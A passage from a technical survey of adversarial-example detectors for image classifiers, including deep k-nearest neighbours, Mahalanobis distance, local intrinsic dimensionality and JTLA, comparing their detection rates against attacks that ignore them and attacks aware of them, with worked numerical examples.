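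DkNN does worse on credibility. The images made with the stand-in had an average credibility of 0.46 with an average $\ell_2$ change of 3.0, whereas Sitawarin and Wagner's $\ell_\infty$ attack had reached only 0.10 with a larger change of 3.5. A threshold of 0.5 caught 71.42% of Li and colleagues' attacks but rejected 47.54% of clean images, again just below the theoretical limit of about 50%.

The two credibility scales may differ. In Sitawarin and Wagner's version, more than half of clean images scored above 0.9, so at most about 45% could have scored below 0.5. But the difference in scales is probably too small to explain a gap between 0.10 and 0.46.

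### The smallest change that works

Accuracy under attack depends on how large a change the researcher allows. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, instead looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would give each image a wrong label. A larger average change means a more robust model. They also improved their earlier attack, mainly by updating the set of relevant training images as the attack altered the image.

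Besides DkNN, they tested two simpler designs. One was single-layer DkNN, which searches for neighbours at only one late layer. They had proposed it in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, where they claimed it surpassed the best existing defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

The other design comes from Dubey and colleagues, in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019). They assume that an attack pushes a picture away from the set of natural images, so they classify its nearest neighbours from a database of about 50 billion web images instead of the picture itself. They tested the defence only against attackers with limited knowledge of it.

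The 2020 study tested all three designs on MNIST, using an ordinary network and one adversarially trained on PGD examples. Each average covers the first 100 test images that the model labelled correctly.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change found by 2019 attack | Change found by 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Single-layer DkNN | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Dubey and colleagues' design | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
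| DkNN, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer DkNN, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' design, adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Without any neighbour search, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool the ordinary network and 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained one. None of the six neighbour-based models reached 2.83. Adding DkNN to an ordinary network increased the required change by only about 26%. Dubey and colleagues' design was easier to fool than the ordinary network.

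Under the 2019 attack, single-layer DkNN with adversarial training appeared to beat adversarial training alone, at 2.93 against 2.83. The better attack reduced the DkNN figure to 2.30. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in other defences, where apparent robustness disappeared under improved attacks.

Adding DkNN's neighbour search to the adversarially trained network raised clean accuracy from 96.5% to 97.7% but reduced the change needed to fool the network from 2.83 to 2.46. A defender who cares more about clean accuracy might accept that trade-off.

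An attacker needed a larger change (2.19) to fool ordinary nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels, which uses no neural network, than to fool DkNN on an ordinary network. The pixel search labelled only 96.7% of clean images correctly, and pixel distances work much worse on photographs than on centred digits. Even so, the hidden layers that make DkNN accurate also seem to make it easier for an attacker to give an image the wrong neighbours.

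All these figures are upper limits on the smallest change needed, because a search can miss a smaller one. In a simpler test on raw pixels with $k = 1$, Sitawarin and Wagner could compute the exact minimum, and the changes their attack needed were about 11% larger.

### Attacks that also need high credibility

The smallest changes gave images with very low credibility, so a detector could still reject them. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore ran another search that accepted an image only if a large number of its neighbours had the wrong label. The attack needed an average change of 3.39 for about 98% of the neighbours to have the wrong label, which gave a credibility of at least 0.275. It needed an average change of 4.03 for all of them to have the wrong label, which gave a credibility of 1.

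These changes are large for MNIST. A person can see them clearly, and the altered images contain recognizable features of the wrong digit. This is the best evidence for DkNN, because it supports Papernot and McDaniel's view that an attack has to change the picture's meaning to get strong support from the training data. The 3.39 is also higher than the 2.83 for adversarial training alone.

That comparison ignores the clean images a defender would reject. To force the attacker to 3.39, the defender would need a credibility threshold of about 0.275, which could reject more than a quarter of clean images, while the adversarially trained network rejects none. The neighbours of clean MNIST images have such uniform labels that six mismatches out of 300 lower credibility to about 0.275.

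Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good way to filter out $\ell_2$ attacks on MNIST, but note that a better attack could prove this wrong. *AdvKNN* reports an average credibility of 0.46 at a change of 3.0, which is a reason to doubt their conclusion, although the two studies used different attacks and report their results differently.

### Attackers with less access

DkNN also does better when the attacker doesn't have the defender's network. Li and colleagues took the MNIST images they had made against one network and tested them on LeNet5, an older design. With BIM and the stand-in, LeNet5 alone labelled 47.55% of the images correctly, and DkNN built on LeNet5 labelled 70.04% correctly. The attack lost most of its effect when transferred to LeNet5, and the neighbour search corrected many of the remaining errors.

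A defender can't count on this, because attackers can train their own copies and tune their attacks to work on several networks. Carlini and Wagner did so against one of the ten detectors they tested, and fooled a separately trained version 98% of the time by allowing larger changes to the inputs.

### How far the MNIST results apply

Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, which probably makes DkNN look better than it would on photographs. In the 2017 study, kernel density estimation also looked better on MNIST than on photographs.

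The size of the changes is another reason for caution. In that study, the average adversarial change was 2.05 for an unprotected MNIST network and only 0.17 for a CIFAR-10 network. Forcing a credibility of 0.275 on MNIST took about 2.4 times the change needed to fool the network alone. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds on CIFAR-10, but if it did, the attacker would need a change of about 0.4. Carlini and Wagner found that even a change of 1.1 was imperceptible on CIFAR-10, so the attack could get a high credibility without visibly altering the picture. A defence that seems to work on MNIST because attacks become visible could easily fail on CIFAR-10.

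Related detectors have done badly against informed attackers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* found that such an attacker could evade every detector it tested that relies on distances between representations, though the attacks used much larger changes than ordinary ones. The researchers initially set one detector's threshold on the data used to fit it, which made it seem to catch every attack, but it also wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images. DkNN's separate calibration set prevents this particular error.

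The evidence against Dubey and colleagues' design is weaker than that against DkNN. Sitawarin and Wagner tested a small version on MNIST that used the ordinary training set as its database, and they don't claim that the full system would fail on ImageNet. But they argue that their attack is stronger than the ones in the original evaluation, so it is hard to tell whether the full system is robust.

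DkNN's results on ImageNet classes and newer networks don't show whether it withstands an attacker who knows about the neighbour check either, because they come from attacks on the network alone. Tramèr and colleagues point out that automated tools such as AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* proposes an attack aimed at defences that use neighbours in the hidden layers, and tests its own detector against that attack.

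A more informative test of DkNN would use photographs and an attack that tries to maximize credibility. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, and DkNN can roughly guarantee that false-alarm rate with 750 calibration images and a threshold of 0.01. The 2019 and 2020 studies of DkNN don't report that detection rate. At a threshold of 0.1, more than a quarter of the successful attacks on MNIST passed, and lowering the threshold to 0.01 would let through at least as many.

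## Measuring distance to each class inside the network

DkNN has to store every layer's representation of the whole training set, and it counts the neighbours' labels regardless of their distance from the input. Two other scores from 2018 use distances instead and need far less stored data. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's representation lies from each class's average, adjusted for how much the classes normally vary in each direction. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of training examples grows with distance from the input.

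Both scores detected standard attacks well in their designers' tests. LID later failed against high-confidence attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The Mahalanobis score is better than LID at detecting attacks it wasn't trained on, but small changes to an unfamiliar image, chosen to reduce its measured distance, can make it look normal.

### Class means and a shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Mahalanobis score. They take a trained network and summarise its training data with one mean per class and a single covariance matrix. If $f(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at some layer and class $c$ has $N_c$ of the $N$ training examples, then

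$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (f(x_i) - \mu_c)(f(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each activation varies around its class mean and which activations vary together. All classes share it. The score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training examples vary little. The maximum selects the closest class, so a score near zero means the input looks typical of some class.

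Lee and colleagues justify the formula by a link to softmax. Suppose the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The squared distance to class $c$ expands to

$$f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the distances into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $f(x)$, which is the form of a softmax output layer. The Mahalanobis score therefore keeps a term that softmax confidence leaves out, and this term grows as the representation moves away from the origin in any direction.

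Other distributions can lead to the same softmax formula, so the link doesn't prove that real representations are Gaussian. But Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own output on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

The summary also takes little memory. The last hidden layer of their ResNet has 512 activations, so ten class means and one covariance matrix take about 1.1 MB at four bytes per number. Storing that layer's activations for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 102 MB.

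### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The "cat" mean is (0, 0) and the "dog" mean is (4, −2). Within each class, the first activation has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. If an input differs from a class mean by $(a, b)$, its squared Mahalanobis distance to that class is $a^2/4 + b^2/0.25$.

| Input | Euclidean distance to cat | Euclidean distance to dog | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cat | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dog |
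|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (3, 0) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 16.25 |
| Q = (0, 2) | 2.00 | 5.66 | 16 | 68 |

By Euclidean distance, P is closest to the dogs, and Q looks slightly more normal than P because it is 2.00 from its nearest class. By Mahalanobis distance, P is a fairly ordinary cat and Q is very unusual. P differs from the cat mean along the activation that varies a lot, whereas Q is four standard deviations from that mean along the activation that hardly varies. If the classes were Gaussian, about a third of cats would be further from the mean than P, but only about one in 3,000 would be further than Q.

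### Adjusting the input and weighting the layers

Before computing the final score, Lee and colleagues change the input slightly so that it scores higher:

$$\hat{x} = x + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The step has the same form as FGSM but moves the input towards its closest class. In the paper's experiments, this step often made normal and abnormal inputs easier to separate.

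They also compute a score at several layers. To keep the covariance matrices small, they first average each feature map, leaving one number per channel. The final score is a weighted sum $\sum_\lambda \alpha_\lambda M_\lambda(x)$, where $M_\lambda$ is the score at layer $\lambda$. They fit the weights $\alpha_\lambda$ with a logistic regression that separates normal inputs from abnormal ones using their layer scores. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero, whereas DkNN gives every layer the same number of votes. Lower layers often worked better than the last one, for example at detecting DeepFool attacks on a CIFAR-10 network.

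Lee and colleagues tested the contribution of each step by giving SVHN house numbers to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rates were:

| Score | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% |
| With input adjustment | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% |
| With both | 96.4% |

The two additions together raised the detection rate by more than 40 percentage points, so the distance formula accounts for only part of the improvement over softmax confidence. The defender has to tune both additions on examples.

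### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) start from how volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ball by 8. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so one can estimate the dimension of the data around a point by counting the training examples within two different distances of it. If 10 lie within a distance of 1 and 40 lie within a distance of 2, the data around that point look two-dimensional, because $\ln(40/10)/\ln(2/1) = 2$.

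LID is the limit of this growth rate close to the input. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random example lies within distance $r$, then

$$\text{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1 \leq \dots \leq r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

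For example, four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4 give about 15. Neighbours at nearly equal distances produce a high estimate because, in many dimensions, most of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

Multiplying all the distances by ten leaves the LID estimate unchanged, so LID measures how the neighbours are spread out, not how close they are. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points with the same mean distance to their neighbours and the same local density, but estimated LIDs of 4.36 and 1.53.

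Adversarial examples are expected to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Clean images vary in few ways compared with their number of pixels, but an attacker can change every pixel independently and push an image off the region where clean images lie. The image's neighbours in a hidden layer may then come from several such regions, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, and it depends on how the attack changes the hidden-layer representations.

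LID uses class labels less directly than DkNN or the Mahalanobis score does. Its estimator uses only distances, so labels affect it only because the network learned its representations from them.

For each input, Ma and colleagues estimate LID at every layer using a random batch of 100 clean images, with $k$ set to 20 or 30. They then train a logistic regression on these estimates to detect adversarial examples. The training data include images with random noise, labeled as normal so that the detector won't flag harmless noise as an attack.

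### Results on attacks used in training

Ma and colleagues compared LID with a detector that combines kernel density with how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. They tested each detector on the attack they had trained it on. The attacks included a one-step gradient attack closely related to FGSM and two forms of BIM, one that stops when the label flips and one that always takes 50 steps. Each cell gives LID's AUROC, then the combined detector's.

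| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.969 / 0.824 | 0.824 / 0.704 | 0.976 / 0.869 |
| BIM, early stop | 0.996 / 0.992 | 0.825 / 0.813 | 0.876 / 0.836 |
| BIM, 50 steps | 0.998 / 0.988 | 0.998 / 0.989 | 0.997 / 0.995 |
| JSMA | 0.922 / 0.901 | 0.959 / 0.889 | 0.951 / 0.932 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.992 / 0.954 | 0.989 / 0.938 | 0.976 / 0.907 |

LID did better in all 15 cases, although the margin was often small.

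Lee and colleagues then compared the Mahalanobis score with LID on two types of network, three datasets and four attacks. The Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations. Its largest gains were against the Carlini-Wagner attack. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.822 for LID and 0.559 for a score combining kernel density and softmax confidence.

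LID's 0.822 is far below the 0.989 that Ma and colleagues reported for the same attack and dataset. The two studies used different networks and may have used different attack settings, so it isn't clear which figure is more typical. The two LID figures differ by more than LID and the Mahalanobis score did in Lee and colleagues' test.

### What changes when the weights come from attacks

DkNN computes credibility using only clean data. A detector with learned weights also needs examples of attacks, so its results depend on how similar future attacks are to those examples. Conformal calibration can still limit its false alarms but doesn't guarantee that it will detect new kinds of attacks.

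A detector trained on one attack can even rate adversarial images from another as less suspicious than clean images. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on one-step attacks using only the variability of predictions, and its AUROC against 50-step BIM on CIFAR-10 was 0.027. The one-step attack left images with unstable predictions, so the detector learned to treat instability as a sign of attack. The 50-step attack moved images so far past the class boundary that their predictions were more stable than those of clean images.

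LID transferred much better in the same test, with an AUROC of 0.916 against 50-step BIM and 0.933 against Carlini-Wagner. These scores are still useful, though lower than the 0.998 and 0.989 it reached after training on those attacks.

Lee and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on more datasets. The table shows their ResNet results, first for detectors trained on the same attack they were tested on, then for detectors trained only on FGSM.

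| Dataset | Attack | LID, same attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | LID, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | BIM | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.558 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 0.720 | 0.853 | 0.632 | 0.820 |
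| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.750 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.907 | 0.972 | 0.849 | 0.954 |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 0.924 | 0.957 | 0.673 | 0.722 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.766 | 0.867 |

The Mahalanobis score transferred better than LID in every row. LID's AUROC against BIM on CIFAR-100 fell almost to chance. Even the Mahalanobis score dropped a lot against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, probably because DeepFool makes much smaller changes than FGSM and so affects the layers differently.

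The choice of training examples matters for out-of-distribution images too. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet at a 5% false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis score caught 91.9% of SVHN images when Lee and colleagues tuned it on SVHN images, but only 41.9% when they tuned it on FGSM attacks. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, tuning on FGSM attacks instead of TinyImageNet photographs reduced detection of TinyImageNet photographs only from 97.1% to 95.5%. A defender can't tell in advance how much detection will drop for a new kind of input.

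### Why Mahalanobis distance works

The assumption that every class has the same covariance is implausible. In a network with a softmax output, classes tend to spread outwards from the origin in different directions, so each class varies most along its own direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, investigated why the score works anyway.

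They split the squared distance into separate directions:

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here the directions are the principal components of the training data, $y_i$ is the input's deviation along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data in that direction. When $\lambda_i$ is small, even a small deviation adds a lot to the distance, as it did for input Q in the two-dimensional example.

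On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the nine directions with the most variance contained almost everything needed for classification. A classifier that used only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512. A classifier that used the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. For detecting SVHN images, the result was the reverse:

| Distance at the last hidden layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 0.939 |
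| Mahalanobis, directions 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis, directions 10 to 512 | 0.941 |
| Mahalanobis to one overall mean, without classes | 0.939 |
| Euclidean | 0.893 |

Most of the evidence that an input is abnormal comes from directions that hardly matter for classification. Class labels were also unnecessary, because replacing the ten class means with a single overall mean did not change the AUROC. The score seems to work mainly by detecting variation that the classifier does not use, although Lee and colleagues presented it as a classifier's confidence.

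Kamoi and Kobayashi's comparison uses out-of-distribution images. They also found that FGSM images vary more than clean ones along the low-variance directions, which suggests a similar explanation for adversarial examples. An ordinary attack isn't designed to keep an image's features normal along those directions, but an attacker who knows about the detector can add that goal to the attack's objective.

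Kamoi and Kobayashi improved out-of-distribution detection by adding ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax confidence. For adversarial examples, however, the combination was less reliable against unseen attacks. This is consistent with how much an attacker can control softmax confidence.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, try to improve the covariance estimate instead. They criticise Lee and colleagues for sharing one covariance across classes and for using an ordinary average that bad training examples can distort. Their own method estimates a separate covariance for each class. One version uses the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest possible determinant, which tends to exclude outliers. Another version excludes individual activations instead of whole examples.

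Protecting against contaminated data is a reasonable aim, but Kamoi and Kobayashi's results give some reason to doubt that separate covariances will matter much for detection, since a version that ignored classes did equally well. The new method also trains its final classifier on both normal and abnormal examples, so it still depends on known attacks.

### High-confidence attacks against LID

Ma and colleagues tested LID against an attacker who knew about it. They added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner objective and ran the attack on 1,000 images. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images when the detector used LID at a single layer, and it always failed when the detector used all layers.

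Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that the attack had got stuck. It had no limit on how far it could change an image, so it should always have been able to find one that worked. The LID penalty is hard to minimise because it depends on the current nearest neighbours. Its gradient shows how to change the distances to those neighbours, but not how to reach a point with different neighbours and a lower LID. DkNN's neighbour vote causes a similar problem for attackers.

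They avoided the problem by using high-confidence adversarial examples, which go well past the class boundary, instead of attacking LID directly. They tested these examples against detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner and FGSM attacks. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.015, less than four steps on the 255-step pixel scale, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2%, and 97% of the attacked images passed detection, compared with 98% of clean ones.

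LID therefore failed even against an attacker who ignored it. Ma and colleagues used Carlini-Wagner examples with $\kappa = 0$, whose neighbours are more likely to come from several classes. A high LID may be a feature of such images rather than of adversarial examples in general. Ma and colleagues said their main goal was to study adversarial examples, not to propose a complete defence, and they left attacks of varying confidence to later work.

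An obvious fix is to train the detector on high-confidence attacks as well. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, using Ma and colleagues' networks. The table gives detection rates for Carlini-Wagner attacks. For the first two columns of results, they trained the detector on attacks with the same $\kappa$ as the test attacks. For the last column, they trained it on attacks with all five $\kappa$ values together.

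| $\kappa$ | MNIST, same $\kappa$ | CIFAR-10, same $\kappa$ | CIFAR-10, all $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 48.9% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

Even when trained on attacks at the same confidence level as the test attacks, the detector missed more than half of the high-confidence ones. Training on a mixture of confidence levels halved detection at $\kappa = 0$ and barely improved it elsewhere. A single weighted sum of layer estimates may not be able to separate clean images from both low-confidence and high-confidence attacks. Lu and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for these detectors, so the figures can't be compared directly with detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

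The detector also did poorly when the attacker made the images on a different network. With EAD at $\kappa = 40$ on MNIST, about 68% of the images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. On CIFAR-10 these attacks succeeded much less often, mainly because most of the images no longer fooled the classifier.

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, apply intrinsic dimension to gradients instead of activations. For each input, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. They add this gradient to a set of gradients from clean images and check whether the set's estimated dimension changes unusually. They expect adversarial examples to have a lower dimension than clean ones, the opposite of Ma and colleagues' prediction for activations. GradID caught at least 92.7% of the adversarial examples from each of five attacks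 on CIFAR-10, and at least 85.4% on photographs from the COCO dataset.

These detection rates call for caution. GradID accepts values between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so it should reject about 20% of clean inputs. Its loss function, as described, also uses the input's true label, which a defender wouldn't have. A defender who did have it could detect an attack by comparing it with the prediction. The comparison leaves out the older LID and Mahalanobis scores, so the results don't show whether GradID improves on either. The tests also focus on attackers who ignore the detector.

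### Attacks on the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score should be easier to attack directly than LID, because it changes smoothly with the input and doesn't depend on a changing list of neighbours. Lee and colleagues' input adjustment already takes a step along the gradient to raise the score, and an attacker can take the same kind of step repeatedly.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a detector that used Mahalanobis distance in a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The detector had to recognise CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, which is difficult because the two datasets look alike. In one example, a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane had a distance of about 2,800, which is typical of CIFAR-10. A perturbation too small to notice reduced the distance to about 600, below the roughly 1,000 typical of CIFAR-100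 images.

Fort attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images in this way, using 30 gradient-sign steps, and measured AUROC at an $\ell_\infty$ change of 1/255:

| Score | AUROC before attack | AUROC after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |

Even with such a small change, the attacked images looked more normal on average than genuine CIFAR-100 images, by both softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance. The relative Mahalanobis distance was more robust. It subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so it measures how much better an input fits a class than the data as a whole. Averaging the scores of several networks also helped.

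An AUROC of 0.718 is still poor, and the attack was simple. Fort did not transfer any images between networks in this test, and the attacker had full access to the score.

The experiment only partly tests Lee and colleagues' detector. Fort attacked the distance at one layer, while their detector combines several layers with learned weights. The images were also unfamiliar from the start, so the attacker only had to make them look normal. An attacker who starts from an ordinary photograph must also change its predicted label, which could require a larger perturbation.

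These differences might make the full detector harder to fool, but they don't remove the weakness. An attacker can add the weighted sum of layer scores to the classification loss and follow the combined gradient. The sign function in the input adjustment has no useful gradient, but the attacker can skip that step while searching for adversarial examples, then test the results on the full detector.

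## Combining evidence from several layers in one statistical test

DkNN adds up mismatched neighbours over all layers, so a mismatch counts the same wherever it occurs. But clean images usually have more mismatches in early layers than in late ones. Suppose clean images average 30 mismatches among 75 neighbours at the first layer, give or take 10, and 1 at the last layer, give or take 2. An image with 30 mismatches at the first layer and 10 at the last would be very unusual at the last layer, but its total would be only 9 above average. That is less than the ordinary variation at the first layer, so the image's credibility would hardly fall.

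This may partly explain why DkNN did so badly when Cohen and colleagues ran it on every layer. Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues proposed JTLA (joint statistical testing across layers for anomalies) in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2021. JTLA first compares each layer's neighbours with what is normal for that layer, then combines the results.

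### Comparing neighbour labels with what is normal

JTLA needs a trained network and a set of labelled clean images that the network didn't train on. The defender runs these images through the network and stores their representations at each layer, their true labels and the network's predictions. The raw pixels count as an extra layer. JTLA looks for a new input's neighbours among these images, whereas DkNN looks among the training images.

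Early layers have too many activations to search quickly, so Raghuram and colleagues compress them. In their CIFAR-10 network, they reduce the first convolutional layer's 65,536 activations to 330 numbers. They set the number of neighbours to $k = n^{0.4}$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of clean examples, so $k$ is 37 for 8,000 examples.

At each layer, JTLA compares the labels of the input's neighbours with the usual labels for a given class. If $k_i$ of the $k$ neighbours have label $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the usual share of that label for class $c$ at layer $\lambda$, the test statistic is

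$$T_\lambda(x, c) = \sum_i k_i \ln \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

This is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the input's own label shares fit its neighbours' labels than the usual shares do. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

For example, suppose that images of a handwritten 4 usually have 80% of their neighbours labelled "4", 15% labelled "9" and 5% with other labels, which for simplicity count as one class. With $k = 20$:

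| | "4" | "9" | Other | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual counts | 16 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Image A | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Image B | 14 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |

Both images have six mismatches, so DkNN would treat them alike. JTLA gives image B a much higher value because a 4 often has neighbours labelled "9" but rarely has five neighbours with other labels. Raghuram and colleagues note that DkNN's count is a special case of this statistic with only two groups of labels, the predicted class and everything else.

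At each layer, JTLA computes the statistic once by comparing the input with clean images that the network assigned to the same class, and then once for each possible class by comparing it with clean images that truly belong to that class. An altered 6 that the network classifies as a 5 should look unusual among images predicted as "5" but fairly ordinary among real 6s. DkNN's credibility score, by contrast, uses only how well the best-fitting label fits.

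### From layer statistics to a score

The statistic's normal range differs between layers, so JTLA converts each value to a p-value. The p-value is the share of clean images in the comparison group whose statistic is at least as high. It resembles DkNN's p-value, but JTLA computes one for every layer and class. A p-value of 0.02 is equally rare at every layer, which makes the layers comparable.

The main version of JTLA combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. This is equivalent to multiplying the p-values. Take an altered 6 that a three-layer network calls a 5:

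| Layer | p-value among images predicted "5" | p-value among true 6s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.0084 |

If $q_{\hat{c}}$ is the product for the predicted class and $q_c$ is the product for a possible true class $c$, the score is

$$S(x) = \ln \frac{\max_{c \neq \hat{c}} q_c}{q_{\hat{c}}}$$

If no other class has a higher product than "6", the score is $\ln(0.0084/0.0006) = \ln 14 \approx 2.6$. An ordinary image of a 5 might have a product of 0.12 for "5" and 0.0000005 for the next-best class, giving a score of about −12.4. A clean image that the network gets wrong should score between these two, since it tends to fit both classes moderately well.

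The score would work badly on an out-of-distribution input, which may not fit any class. A photograph of a dog might have a product of 0.0006 for the predicted class and 0.0001 for the best alternative, which would give it a score of −1.8, lower than that of the altered 6. JTLA therefore leaves out the numerator for such inputs and uses $-\ln q_{\hat{c}}$, which is 7.4 for the dog and 2.1 for the ordinary 5.

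The defender then picks an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold from the scores of clean images. With 8,000 clean images and a rate of 1%, the detector rejects any input that scores as high as the top 80. The 1% rate is an estimate and lacks the guarantee that conformal calibration gives DkNN, because JTLA uses the same images to work out what is normal and to set the threshold. Keeping a separate calibration set for the final score could provide a similar guarantee.

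### When layers repeat each other

Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent. For three independent p-values with product $P$, the chance that a clean image has a product this low is

$$P \left(1 - \ln P + \frac{(\ln P)^2}{2}\right)$$

For the altered 6 and its predicted class, $P = 0.0006$ and the combined p-value is 0.022. But each layer computes its output from the layer below, so an image that looks unusual at one layer often looks unusual at the next.

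Suppose, as an extreme case, that all three layers always have the same p-value. If that value is 0.1, the product is 0.001 and the formula gives a combined p-value of 0.032, although the correct value is 0.1. A detector that rejected images with a combined p-value below 0.05 would reject 12.3% of clean images instead of 5%. At a cut-off of 0.01, it would reject 6.1% instead of 1%.

JTLA avoids this error because it sets its threshold from the scores of real clean images instead of the formula. Dependence can still put inputs in the wrong order, however. In the next example, the two late layers always have the same p-value:

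| | Early layer | Late layer 1 | Late layer 2 | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0064 | 0.029 |
| Image B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.136 |

Image B has the lower product, so it looks more suspicious. If the repeated layer counted only once, the products would be 0.008 for A and 0.05 for B, and A would look more suspicious. No threshold on the product can correct this order.

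Raghuram and colleagues tried three ways of dealing with dependence. The first replaces the product with the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest p-values and so is less affected by repetition. The second adds a p-value for each pair of layers, equal to the share of clean images that are at least as unusual at both layers. If two layers usually agree, being unusual at both isn't much rarer than being unusual at one, and the pair's p-value reflects this. Their CIFAR-10 network has eight layers, counting the pixels, so there are 28 pairs. The third method treats an image's statistics from all layers as one point and measures how far it lies from the points of clean images.

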